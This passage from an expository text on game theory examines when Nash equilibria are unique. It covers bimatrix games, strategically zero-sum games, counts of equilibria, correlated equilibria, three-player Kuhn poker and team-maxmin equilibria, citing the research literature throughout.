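where x and y lie between −2 and 2. Player 1's part of the payoff has peaks near x = 1 and x = −1, and player 2's part has valleys near y = 1 and y = −1. The game therefore has four local equilibria, all of them strict and isolated, and they persist after any small smooth change. Only the one near (1, −1) is an equilibrium in the full sense, because in the others at least one player would gain from a large move. Someone who finds a local equilibrium by small improvements therefore still has to check large deviations.

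A smooth game may also have no local equilibrium. In the game on the road, player 2 always wants to move towards player 1, who always wants to move away. The game has an equilibrium only because the players can randomise.

Finite games played with mixed strategies are smooth games, but Mazumdar and Ratliff count such games, whose payoffs are linear in each player's own mixed strategy, among the exceptions to their theorem. In matching pennies, for example, the unique equilibrium is not strict, because every strategy of player 1 has an expected payoff of 0 when player 2 mixes evenly. The theorem for finite games covers them only because it concerns generic payoff tables, not generic smooth functions of the players' probabilities.

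## Two players whose interests are not strictly opposed

Few real conflicts are purely zero-sum. Two firms competing for the same customers, for example, both lose from a price war. When a game is not zero-sum, each player needs a separate payoff table, A for player 1 and B for player 2, and the pair is called a bimatrix game. The minimax theorem no longer applies, and equilibria need not be interchangeable. But a game can still have only one equilibrium, especially if the players have little in common.

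### Adding a small common interest

Jansen's theorem (*Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, 1981) guarantees that a zero-sum game with one equilibrium still has only one after we add a small enough common interest to the players' payoffs.

Viossat divides the proof into three parts, two of which also appear in the zero-sum case. First, a slightly changed game has equilibria only near the original equilibrium. Second, a unique equilibrium of a two-player game is quasi-strict. Together, these imply that every equilibrium of the new game has the same supports as the original, and that no unused strategy does as well as the used ones.

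The third ingredient is linearity. Suppose the new game had two equilibria in which player 1 uses different strategies, x and x′. Both make the actions player 2 uses equally good for player 2, and so does every point on the line through x and x′. Moving along this line beyond x′, we reach a last point that still belongs to an equilibrium. There, either an action player 1 was using has just reached probability zero, or an action player 2 was not using has just become as good as the ones in use. The first two ingredients rule out both cases.

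How small the common interest must be depends on the game. Suppose two rival firms can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one. A firm that switches alone loses one unit to its rival, and if both switch, each gains c:

| | Firm 2 keeps | Firm 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Firm 1 switches** | −1, 1 | c, c |

At c = 0 the game is zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is for both firms to keep the old technology. This remains the only equilibrium for every c below 1. If c is above 1, there are two more equilibria, one in which both firms switch and a mixed one in which each switches with probability 1/c. If a lone switcher lost only 0.01 to its rival, any c above 0.01 would create the extra equilibria.

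### From matching pennies to coordination

Let M be the payoff matrix of matching pennies, with 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Give player 1 the payoffs (1 + t)M and player 2 the payoffs (t − 1)M. Both players then receive an extra t when the coins match and lose an extra t when they differ:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1 + t, t − 1 | −1 − t, 1 − t |
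| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1 − t, 1 − t | 1 + t, t − 1 |

- For t from 0 up to but not including 1, player 2 still prefers a mismatch. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins.
- At t = 1, player 2 always receives 0 and has no reason to prefer any action. Player 2 can show heads with any probability, and player 1 replies with the likelier side. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1 can also do anything. The game has a continuum of equilibria.
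- For t above 1, both players want to match. Both showing heads, both showing tails and both tossing fair coins are the three equilibria.

Only t = 1 is exceptional. At t = 1.5, for example, player 1 loses five units by moving away from a match, and player 2 loses one. If we change each of the eight payoffs by less than 0.5, both matches remain strict equilibria, meaning that either player would lose by moving alone. A 2 × 2 game with two strict equilibria always has exactly one more, a mixed one. So the games within this range, which form an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, all have exactly three equilibria.

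Games with several equilibria are common even when payoffs are random. If we draw all eight payoffs of a 2 × 2 game independently from one continuous distribution, the number of equilibria depends on four comparisons between payoffs, two for each player, which are independent and equally likely to go either way. Two of the 16 possible patterns give three equilibria and the rest give one, so one such game in eight has three equilibria.

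### Zero-sum games in disguise

For t below 1, the game above is matching pennies with rescaled payoffs. Player 2's payoffs are player 1's multiplied by −(1 − t)/(1 + t), which is negative, and multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number does not change that player's choices.

Robert Aumann called a game strictly competitive if any change of mixed strategies that benefits one player harms the other. The games on the path are strictly competitive for t below 1. Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that in every strictly competitive two-player game, one player's losses are the other's gains multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, as *Polytime Algorithms for One-to-Many Matching Games* (2021) precisely states the result. Aumann had claimed in 1961 that these games are equivalent to zero-sum games, and *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*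 (2019) reports that others often repeated the claim without a formal proof.

Adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the opponent's action can also disguise a zero-sum game. The player can't influence this amount, so it changes no best reply. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call a game zero-sum equivalent if such additions can turn it into a zero-sum game. They show that two-player zero-sum-equivalent games with finitely many actions generically have a unique equilibrium.

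Kannan and Theobald show in *Games of fixed rank* that a two-player game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game if the two payoffs in row i and column j always add up to u(i) + v(j). Subtracting v(j) from player 1's payoff and u(i) from player 2's makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. Generic uniqueness carries over to these games because almost all of them reduce to a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium.

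This strengthens the conclusion of an earlier example, in which two firms compete for a fixed market and each pays a cost for some of its actions. By Jansen's theorem, the equilibrium stays unique if the costs are small. The payoffs sum to the size of the market, minus one cost that depends only on firm 1's action and another that depends only on firm 2's. The game is therefore zero-sum equivalent however large the costs are, and it has one equilibrium for almost all market shares and costs.

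Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced strategically zero-sum games in 1978, a class that includes both kinds of disguise. A game belongs to this class if κA + B has the form u(i) + v(j) for some positive number κ. The zero-sum game with payoffs κa(i, j) − v(j) for player 1 then has the same equilibria, and we can apply the three checks to it.

For a 2 × 2 game, a suitable κ exists if a(1, 1) − a(1, 2) − a(2, 1) + a(2, 2) and the corresponding sum for B have opposite signs. On the path, these sums are 4(1 + t) and 4(t − 1), which have opposite signs exactly when t is below 1. The signs are opposite in half of random 2 × 2 games, which are therefore strategically zero-sum. All the games with three equilibria are in the other half. Larger games are rarely strategically zero-sum. The 3 × 3 games that are have only 15 dimensions in a space of 18, so they have measure zero.

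Hwang and Rey-Bellet also prove that every game splits uniquely into a zero-sum-equivalent game and a common-interest game in which every row and column sums to zero. The common-interest part of a two-player game is the average of the two payoff tables, with the row and column means subtracted from each entry and the overall mean added back. This part is tM on the path and (c/4)M in the technology game.

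The size of this part does not determine whether the equilibrium is unique. Along the path, the equilibrium stops being unique when the coefficient of M reaches 1. In the technology game, this happens at 1/4, or at 0.0025 if a player who switches alone loses only 0.01.

### Finitely many equilibria, and an odd number

Wilson and Harsanyi's theorem that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria still applies when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson had already proved the two-player case in 1964. According to Vujić's *Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions* (2022), Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller extended Lemke and Howson's argument to more players in 1971 but did not prove that enough games meet its conditions.

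*A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) gives a short version of the two-player proof. Each action of either player has its own label. A mixed strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it does not use and of the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every label appears on at least one of the two, because each action must be either unused or a best reply. The proof also counts an artificial equilibrium in which neither player plays anything, which has every label because all actions are unused.

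In a typical game, the pairs that carry every label except possibly one chosen label form separate paths and loops. A path can end only where the chosen label also appears, so both its ends are equilibria, and each equilibrium is the end of exactly one path. The total number of equilibria is therefore even, and excluding the artificial one leaves an odd number of real ones.

In the path example with t above 1, suppose the chosen label is player 1's heads. From the artificial equilibrium, player 1 starts playing heads. Player 2's best reply is heads, and player 1's best reply to that is also heads, so the path ends with both players showing heads. Another path starts with both showing tails. Player 1 shifts probability towards heads until player 2 is indifferent, and player 2 then does the same until player 1 is indifferent. This path ends with each player showing heads with probability 1/2.

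Lloyd Shapley showed in 1974 that each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and that the two ends of a path have opposite indices. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, so the indices of the real equilibria add up to 1. In a generic game every pure equilibrium has index +1, so a game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones. Vujić credits this result to Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti.

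The index of the fair-coin equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of the Jacobian used earlier to define regular equilibria. On the path, this determinant is 1 − t², which is positive for t below 1, zero at t = 1 and negative for t above 1. When the index changes from +1 to −1 as t passes 1, two new equilibria with index +1 must appear to keep the total at 1.

An exceptional game can have an even number of equilibria. At c = 1, the technology game has exactly two, one where both firms keep and one where both switch. If c is slightly lower, the equilibrium where both switch disappears. If c is slightly higher, that equilibrium splits into a pure and a mixed equilibrium.

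### How many equilibria there can be

Suppose two players have the same n actions, and each receives 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. They are in equilibrium whenever both choose uniformly at random from the same non-empty set of actions. The game therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 when n = 10.

Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that a generic n × n game has at most 2ⁿ − 1 Nash equilibria. According to their abstract, quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they also showed that for every odd number from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1, some n × n game has exactly that many equilibria. Bernhard von Stengel disproved the conjecture in 1999 with a 6 × 6 game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63.

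The conjecture therefore also fails for every larger n. Two games with positive payoffs can be joined into one in which both players receive 0 if they choose actions from different games. Each equilibrium of one game can occur alone or mixed with any equilibrium of the other, so joining games with p and q equilibria gives a game with (p + 1)(q + 1) − 1 equilibria. Joining a 1 × 1 game to von Stengel's gives a 7 × 7 game with 76 × 2 − 1 = 151 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 127.

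In 1997, Hans Keiding found an upper bound on the number of equilibria using a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different corner of the polytope, so there can't be more equilibria than corners. Ickstadt and colleagues improved the bound using the fact that neighbouring corners can't both belong to equilibria with the same index. They settled the last open case of the conjecture, n = 5, with computer calculations on 159,375 types of polytope and further arguments for the rest.

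| Size of game | Conjectured maximum | Actual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 × 5 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 × 6 | 63 | 75 to 111 |
| 7 × 7 | 127 | 151 to 239 |
| 8 × 8 | 255 | 383 to 659 |

For large n, the maximum number of equilibria in a generic n × n game grows at least about as fast as 2.41ⁿ and at most about as fast as 2.6ⁿ. It grows much more slowly if one player has only a few actions. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) proves that the maximum for a generic 3 × n game is 2n + 1 if n is at least 5, and that a generic 4 × 5 game has at most 17 equilibria.

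Constructions with the most equilibria need payoffs of very different sizes, specified to many digits, and Ickstadt and colleagues call them numerically brittle and unlikely to arise in practice. But Andrew McLennan and Johannes Berg showed in 2005 that, for certain distributions of payoffs, the expected number of equilibria in a random game grows exponentially with the size of the game. This growth comes from mixed equilibria. In an n × n game with payoffs drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each of the n² outcomes is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 for every n.

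### One step away from zero-sum

Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald measure how far a game is from zero-sum by the rank of A + B. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a game of rank 1, the sum of the payoffs in row i and column j is a product r(i)·s(j), as when two partners' total payoff is the product of their contributions.

Even games of rank 1 can have many equilibria. In an example by Kannan and Theobald, each player names a whole number from 1 to d and loses the square of the difference between the two numbers. If we add 2j² to player 1's payoff when player 2 names j, and 2i² to player 2's when player 1 names i, the two payoffs sum to 4ij, so the matrix of sums has rank 1. These additions don't change either player's best replies. In equilibrium, both players either name the same number or mix evenly between the same two neighbouring numbers, so the game has 2d − 1 equilibria. Von Stengel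 later constructed n × n games of rank 1 with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria (*Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*, 2012).

*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) shows that the equilibria of a rank-1 game come from a family of zero-sum games. In a rank-1 game, player 1's payoff is a(i, j) and player 2's is −a(i, j) + r(i)·s(j). If r(i) is replaced with a fixed number λ, the payoffs add up to λ·s(j), which depends only on player 2's action, so the new game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. An equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of the original if player 1's average value of r(i) equals λ, because player 2 then faces the same expected payoffs in both.

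The path example has rank 1 for every t other than 0. We can take λ to be a guess at how much more often player 1 shows heads than tails, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. Solving the zero-sum game for that guess gives an actual difference of 2tλ/(1 + t), or the nearer of −1 and 1 if this lies outside the range. The guess must be correct in equilibrium:

- For t below 1, the actual difference is always smaller than a non-zero guess, so only λ = 0 is correct.
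- At t = 1, every guess is correct.
- For t above 1, the guesses −1, 0 and 1 are correct.

Each of these zero-sum games can have a unique equilibrium while the original game has three, because several guesses may be correct.

The method also finds an equilibrium quickly. At the lowest possible guess λ, the actual average is at least λ, and at the highest, it is at most λ. Repeatedly halving the interval between them finds a correct guess in polynomial time. Finding every equilibrium can take much longer, since there may be exponentially many. For games of rank 3 or higher, finding even one equilibrium is as hard as in general two-player games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

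### A unique equilibrium that a mediator can improve on

In a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, a mediator who privately recommends actions adds nothing. This is no longer true in the following game by Moulin and Vial, which Viossat discusses:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

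In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1. Both receive 0 when their choices fall on the diagonal of the payoff matrix, which happens a third of the time.

A mediator can avoid the diagonal by choosing each of the other six outcomes with probability 1/6. If player 1 is told to play row 1, player 2 is equally likely to play column 2 or column 3. Player 1 then receives 3/2 on average from row 1, 1 from row 2 and 1/2 from row 3, and so obeys. By symmetry, the same holds for the other rows and for player 2, so each player receives 3/2 on average.

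Viossat extends the game with a fourth action, opting out. A player who opts out alone receives x, and the other loses 1. If both opt out, both receive 0. For x between 1 and 3/2, both opting out is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict, but the mediator's recommendations form a correlated equilibrium that gives each player 3/2. If x is above 3/2, players would rather opt out than obey, and both opting out is also the only correlated equilibrium.

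A unique Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the players choose independently. If they can observe correlated signals before they act, they may play differently from the equilibrium and both be better off.

### Deciding whether the equilibrium is unique

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel first showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has a unique Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general, according to *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011). A polynomial-time test for uniqueness would therefore give polynomial-time solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

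Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, gave a simpler proof. They turn a logical formula into a game in which players can name true or false values for variables, punish an opponent whose values leave part of the formula unsatisfied, or opt out. Both players opting out is always an equilibrium, and another equilibrium exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether the equilibrium is unique is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. Counting the equilibria is harder still, and both results hold even for symmetric games.

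These results concern the worst case, and many individual games are easy to settle:

- If the game is strategically zero-sum, convert it to a zero-sum game and apply the three checks.
- Otherwise, use linear programs to find the lowest and highest probability that any correlated equilibrium gives to each outcome. If they agree for every outcome, there is only one correlated equilibrium and therefore only one Nash equilibrium. If they differ, as in Moulin and Vial's game, the Nash equilibrium may still be unique.
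- If the game is small, list all its equilibria. The best general method goes through every corner of one player's polytope and looks for a matching corner in the other's, which soon becomes impractical as both players' lists of actions grow.

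## Three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever hurts one player helps the other by the same amount. With three players, payoffs can still add up to zero in every outcome, but one player's loss may go to either opponent, and two players can both gain at the expense of the third. The argument that made equilibria interchangeable no longer holds, and uniqueness is no longer generic. The special class of games built from separate two-player zero-sum games keeps more of the two-player structure.

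### Any two-player game can be made zero-sum

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described how to turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices to make and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The extra player "makes no difference in the original game's strategic structure", as Anatol Rapoport put it in a passage quoted by the blog post *Any N-person Game Whether Zero-sum or Not* (2016).

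These are the payoffs in the coordination game from the first section once the third player is added:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 2, 2, −4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: second** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

The game still has one equilibrium where both active players choose the first action and another where both choose the second. Each is strict, because either player would lose by changing their action alone. The two equilibria give different payoffs, and combining their strategies does not produce another equilibrium. If player 1 follows one and player 2 the other, both get nothing, and either would gain by switching.

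The example also works when player 3 has a choice. Suppose player 3 can give half a unit to each of the others. Giving always lowers player 3's payoff by one unit, so player 3 never does it, and both equilibria remain strict. The game has eight outcomes, so players 1 and 2 have 16 payoffs that can vary freely, and these determine player 3's payoffs. If each of the 16 changes by less than a quarter, player 3 still prefers not to give, and players 1 and 2 each still lose by deviating alone from either equilibrium. These games form a 16-dimensional cube, and each has exactly three equilibria, two strict and one mixed. Because the cube has positive volume, it is false that almost every three-player zero-sum game has one equilibrium.

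The construction also extends two results about two-player games with general payoffs to three-player zero-sum games. A three-player zero-sum game can have exponentially many equilibria, and deciding whether it has only one is NP-hard.

### What an equilibrium strategy still guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game. The opponent cannot lower the player's payoff by deviating, because that would raise the opponent's own payoff, and no deviation from an equilibrium does that. This argument fails with three players. If player 2 switches from the first action to the second while player 1 keeps the same strategy, players 1 and 2 each lose two units and player 3 gains four. Player 1 then receives 0, the lowest payoff player 1 can get in the game, despite playing an equilibrium strategy.

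Each player can still work out what they can guarantee alone. In the coordination game, the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee is 2/3, which they earn by choosing the first action with probability 1/3, whatever player 2 does. The same is true of player 2, while player 3 can guarantee only −4.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 2 | 2 | −4 |
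| Both choose the second action | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Both mix | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| Guaranteed alone | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the amounts the players can guarantee themselves, v and −v, add up to zero, so nothing is left to divide. Here the guaranteed amounts add up to −8/3, and each equilibrium divides the remaining 8/3 differently. Players 1 and 2 get all of it, 4/3 each, if both choose the first action, while player 3 gets all of it if they mix.

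Advice to play an equilibrium strategy is therefore good only if the other players follow the same equilibrium.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

In the coordination game, players who end up in the wrong equilibrium share the loss, but in three-player Kuhn poker, one player can decide how much another loses. Each player antes one chip and receives one of four cards numbered 1 to 4. In turn, they check or bet one chip. Once someone bets, the others fold or call. The remaining player with the highest card wins the pot.

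A strategy for all three players consists of 48 probabilities. Szafron and colleagues showed that 21 of them are forced wherever they matter, since nobody should call with card 1 or fold card 4. They found values for the rest by studying the output of a learning algorithm, then proved that every member of the resulting family of strategies is an equilibrium.

In every member of the family, player 1 begins by checking. Player 2 may then never bet, or may always bet card 4 and bluff a quarter of the time with card 1 and with card 2. These are the two extremes, and player 2's expected payoff is the same in both:

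| Chips per hand | Player 2 never opens the betting | Player 2 bluffs as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| Player 2 | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| Player 3 | 1/24 | 5/96 |

By bluffing, player 2 moves up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3. At most, this is about ten chips in a thousand hands, but it increases player 1's losses by half. Player 1 can't prevent this within the family because none of player 1's choices there affect the result.

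Strategies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. In some equilibria, player 3 bluffs half the time with card 1 after two checks, and player 2 sometimes calls with card 2 after player 1 folds. Player 2 breaks even on these calls. In other equilibria, player 3 bluffs with card 2 instead. Player 3 cannot be bluffing with card 2 if player 2 holds it, so the call always loses. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, this combination raises player 2's loss from 1/48 to 1/32, although each player uses a strategy from some equilibrium. Player 2 can avoid this risk by bluffing equally often with cards 1 and 2 and never making that call. This protects player 2 only against opponents who also choose strategies from the family, and Szafron and colleagues left open whether the game has equilibria outside it.

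In two-player Kuhn poker, player 1's free choice disappeared as soon as the bet differed from the ante. With three players, the power to transfer winnings can persist over a range of pot sizes. Billingham, in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found all the equilibria of a smaller game and showed that one player can shift profit between the other two for every large enough pot. By Kreps and Wilson's theorem, some small change to the payoffs at the endings would remove a continuum of this kind, but the theorem allows changes that stop the payoffs from adding up to zero. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, found that with larger packs the equilibria trace a very complicated curve as the pot grows.

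### A unique equilibrium that a tiny change destroys

Some three-player games do have only one equilibrium. In two-player games, Jansen's theorem ensures that a unique equilibrium stays unique after any small enough change to the payoffs. Viossat gives a game with three players and two actions each for which this fails. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 Left or Right, and player 3 West or East:

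| | West, Left | West, Right | East, Left | East, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 − ε | 1, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Top, Left and West are the players' "first" actions. At ε = 0, player 2 wins one unit by choosing differently from player 1, player 3 by choosing differently from player 2, and player 1 by choosing differently from player 3. The only exception is that everyone wins if all three choose their first action. That outcome is the only equilibrium.

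There is no other equilibrium. If one player uses a pure strategy, then outside the exception the next player must choose differently, the third must differ from the second, and the first must differ from the third. This is impossible with only two actions. If all three players mix, player 1 must be indifferent between Top and Bottom, which requires player 2 to choose Right more often than player 3 chooses East. Likewise, the indifference of players 2 and 3 requires East to be more likely than Bottom and Bottom to be more likely than Right, and these three conditions cannot all hold.

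Now let ε be positive. Suppose players 2 and 3 play Left and West, and player 1 plays Bottom with probability b. Player 1 gets 1 whatever b is. Player 2 gets 1 from Left and 1 − b from Right, so Left is a best reply. Player 3 gets 1 − b from West and 1 − ε + bε from East, so West is still a best reply as long as b is at most ε/(1 + ε). Every such b gives an equilibrium. At ε = 0.01, b can be anything up to about 0.0099. Within this range, a larger b leaves player 1's payoff unchanged but lowers player 3's.

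This happens because Bottom, the action player 1 leaves unused, gives player 1 the same payoff as Top even at ε = 0. Player 1 can't use Bottom in equilibrium there only because player 3 would switch to East if player 1 played it with any positive probability. When ε is positive, player 3 doesn't switch as long as that probability is small enough.

With two players, a unique equilibrium is always quasi-strict, so it cannot have such a tie. Van Damme notes that some three-player games have no quasi-strict equilibrium. The previously known examples had several equilibria, but Viossat's game has a unique equilibrium that is not quasi-strict.

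If a small change to a game with a unique equilibrium creates extra equilibria, they must lie close to the original one, as in continuous games with compact action sets. Such games are also exceptional. Viossat points out that for almost every game, with any number of players, all nearby games have the same number of equilibria. If a game's unique equilibrium is strict, all nearby games also have a unique equilibrium. Viossat did not know whether this is also true when the equilibrium is only quasi-strict and there are more than two players.

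Linear programs can still provide a sufficient test for uniqueness. If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium, and Viossat proved that it stays unique, with the same supports, after small changes to the payoffs. The game above fails the test at ε = 0. Suppose a mediator picks at random one of the six outcomes in which the players do not all choose their first action or all choose their second. A player told to use the first action expects a payoff of 2/3 from obeying and 1/3 from disobeying. A player told to use the second expects 2/3 either way. No player gains by disobeying, so this is another correlated equilibrium.

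### Random games with more players

If all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 for any number of players. But the chance of exactly one pure equilibrium falls as the number of players grows.

With two actions each, the outcomes of a three-player game are the corners of a cube. Each edge is a comparison by one player, equally likely to go either way, and a pure equilibrium is a corner that all three of its edges favour. Counting the sets of corners that can be equilibria together gives these probabilities:

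| Players, with two actions each | No pure equilibrium | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 54.5% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 45.2% | 25.2% |
| Limit for many players | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |

The limit is the Poisson distribution with mean 1. The limit is the same if the number of players is fixed and the number of actions for each player grows. *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games* (Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen, 2010) traces this second result to several earlier papers.

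A game with two or more pure equilibria almost always also has at least one mixed equilibrium, so at least 22% of random three-player games of the smallest size have three or more equilibria. The true share may be higher, since a game with one pure equilibrium or none can have several mixed ones. These percentages do not apply to zero-sum games, because independent payoffs don't add up to zero. But the cube of three-player zero-sum games above shows that multiple equilibria have positive probability there too.

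Ties between payoffs add many more pure equilibria. Kultti and colleagues let payoffs take only a limited number of values, as the rules of many games require. If that number equals the number of actions, a player has about 1.58 best replies on average in large games. The expected number of pure equilibria is 1.58 raised to the power of the number of players, or about 4 with three players and 98 with ten. When payoffs are limited in this way, adding players makes a unique equilibrium very unlikely.

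### A team against one adversary

Uniqueness partly returns when all players but one have the same interests. In a team game, team members receive equal payoffs and a single adversary loses what they gain. The members can agree on a plan beforehand, but they then randomise independently. A team-maxmin profile is a plan that maximises the expected payoff the team can guarantee against any strategy of the adversary.

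*Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games* (Zhang and An, 2020) gives an example in which two team members, A and B, and an adversary each choose 1 or 2. The team receives 10 if A chooses 1 and the other two choose 2, or if A chooses 2 and the other two choose 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. If A chooses 1 with probability p and B chooses 2 with probability q, the team's guaranteed expected payoff is the smaller of 10pq and 10(1 − p)(1 − q). This guarantee is highest, at 2.5, when p = q = 1/2. If the adversary also chooses each number with probability 1/2, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

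The game also has an equilibrium in which A chooses 1, B chooses 2 and the adversary chooses 1. The team receives nothing, and neither member can improve on this alone.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, proved that every team-maxmin profile is part of an equilibrium and that no equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. The second claim holds because in any equilibrium the adversary minimizes the team's payoff given the team's strategies, and that minimum is at most the team-maxmin value.

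*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) proves the first claim using an auxiliary two-player game. One player proposes a new strategy for each team member and receives the sum of the payoffs that these changes would bring if made one at a time, while the adversary tries to keep that sum low. If some proposal beat the current plan against every reply, all the members could move a small step towards it together. The gains would be proportional to the step and the side effects of moving together only to its square, so a small enough step would raise the team's guaranteed payoff. A team-maxmin plan's guaranteed payoff cannot be raised, so the plan is already optimal in the auxiliary game, and the adversary's optimal strategy there leaves no member with a profitable change.

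Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) write in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* that the team's best equilibrium is unique except in degenerate cases. Zhang and An write the same, citing von Stengel and Koller. Their reason is that this equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff than any other, but that alone doesn't rule out a tie. If both matches in the coordination game had a payoff of 2, for example, the team would have two best equilibria.

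The claim is nevertheless true, and it can be proved with the bonuses from the section on infinite games. Suppose the team receives an extra t whenever member A uses a certain action, whatever the others do. Each plan's guarantee changes by t times the probability with which A uses that action. As before, for all but countably many values of t, all team-maxmin profiles give the action the same probability. Varying t traces a line through the space of team games, and parallel lines fill the space, so the exceptions have measure zero. Repeating this for each action of each member shows that almost every team game has only one team-maxmin profile.

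The adversary's equilibrium strategy is also unique in almost every team game. Suppose two different strategies y and y′ each form an equilibrium with the team's plan x. Every adversary action with positive probability in y or y′ gives the team the same payoff against x. Every action a team member uses in x also earns the same against y as against y′. So small changes in the probabilities of the actions the members use have no first-order effect on the sum of the team's payoffs against each adversary action, weighted by y − y′. Sard's theorem rules out this combination of ties for almost every choice of constants added to the team's payoffs, one constant for each adversary action.

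A team game generically has a unique best equilibrium for the team, but it may have other equilibria too. The coordination game with an added player is a team game, and in the version where player 3 can give money away, all nearby team games also have three equilibria. Basilico and colleagues argue that uniqueness lets a defending team predict an attacker's behaviour perfectly, but this requires the members to have agreed on the team's best plan and the attacker to expect it. Without an agreement, the members may do far worse. Basilico and colleagues prove that the ratio between the team's best and worst equilibrium payoffs can be infinite, even with two members, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. Their point about agreement also depends on equal payoffs, because members who value outcomes differently, as in *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025), may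 not agree on which equilibrium is best.

Finding the best plan is also FNP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Linear programming no longer suffices, because the expected payoff contains products of the members' probabilities. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even with two members and three different payoff values.

The adversary doesn't regain a guarantee either. In Zhang and An's example, the adversary flips a fair coin in equilibrium and concedes 2.5 on average, but it concedes 5 if A and B switch together to choosing 1 and 2. The team could guarantee itself 5 if its members shared a secret coin toss. Basilico and colleagues show that a shared signal can multiply what a team secures by up to mⁿ⁻², where m is the number of actions each player has and n is the number of players, including the adversary. The example reaches this limit, which is 2.

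A zero-sum game between two teams may not even have a value. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) gives an example with two teams of two, in which every player shows heads or tails. If teammates match on both teams, the teams play matching pennies for one unit. If they match on only one team, that team wins the unit, and if they match on neither, nobody pays. A team that has to reveal its probabilities first can do no better than have each member toss a fair coin. The opponents then both show the same side and win half a unit on average. Either team therefore loses on average if it commits first, whereas a player in a two-player zero-sum game can reveal its optimal probabilities without harm.

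## Many players in pairwise zero-sum contests

In the coordination game with an added third player, players 1 and 2 gained by matching each other's action, and player 3 lost what they gained. Player 3's payoff therefore depended on the combination of the other two players' actions. A polymatrix game rules out this kind of dependence because each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games against some or all of the others. Each player chooses one action and uses it in all of their games. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* that these games keep some properties of two-player zero-sum games and lose others.

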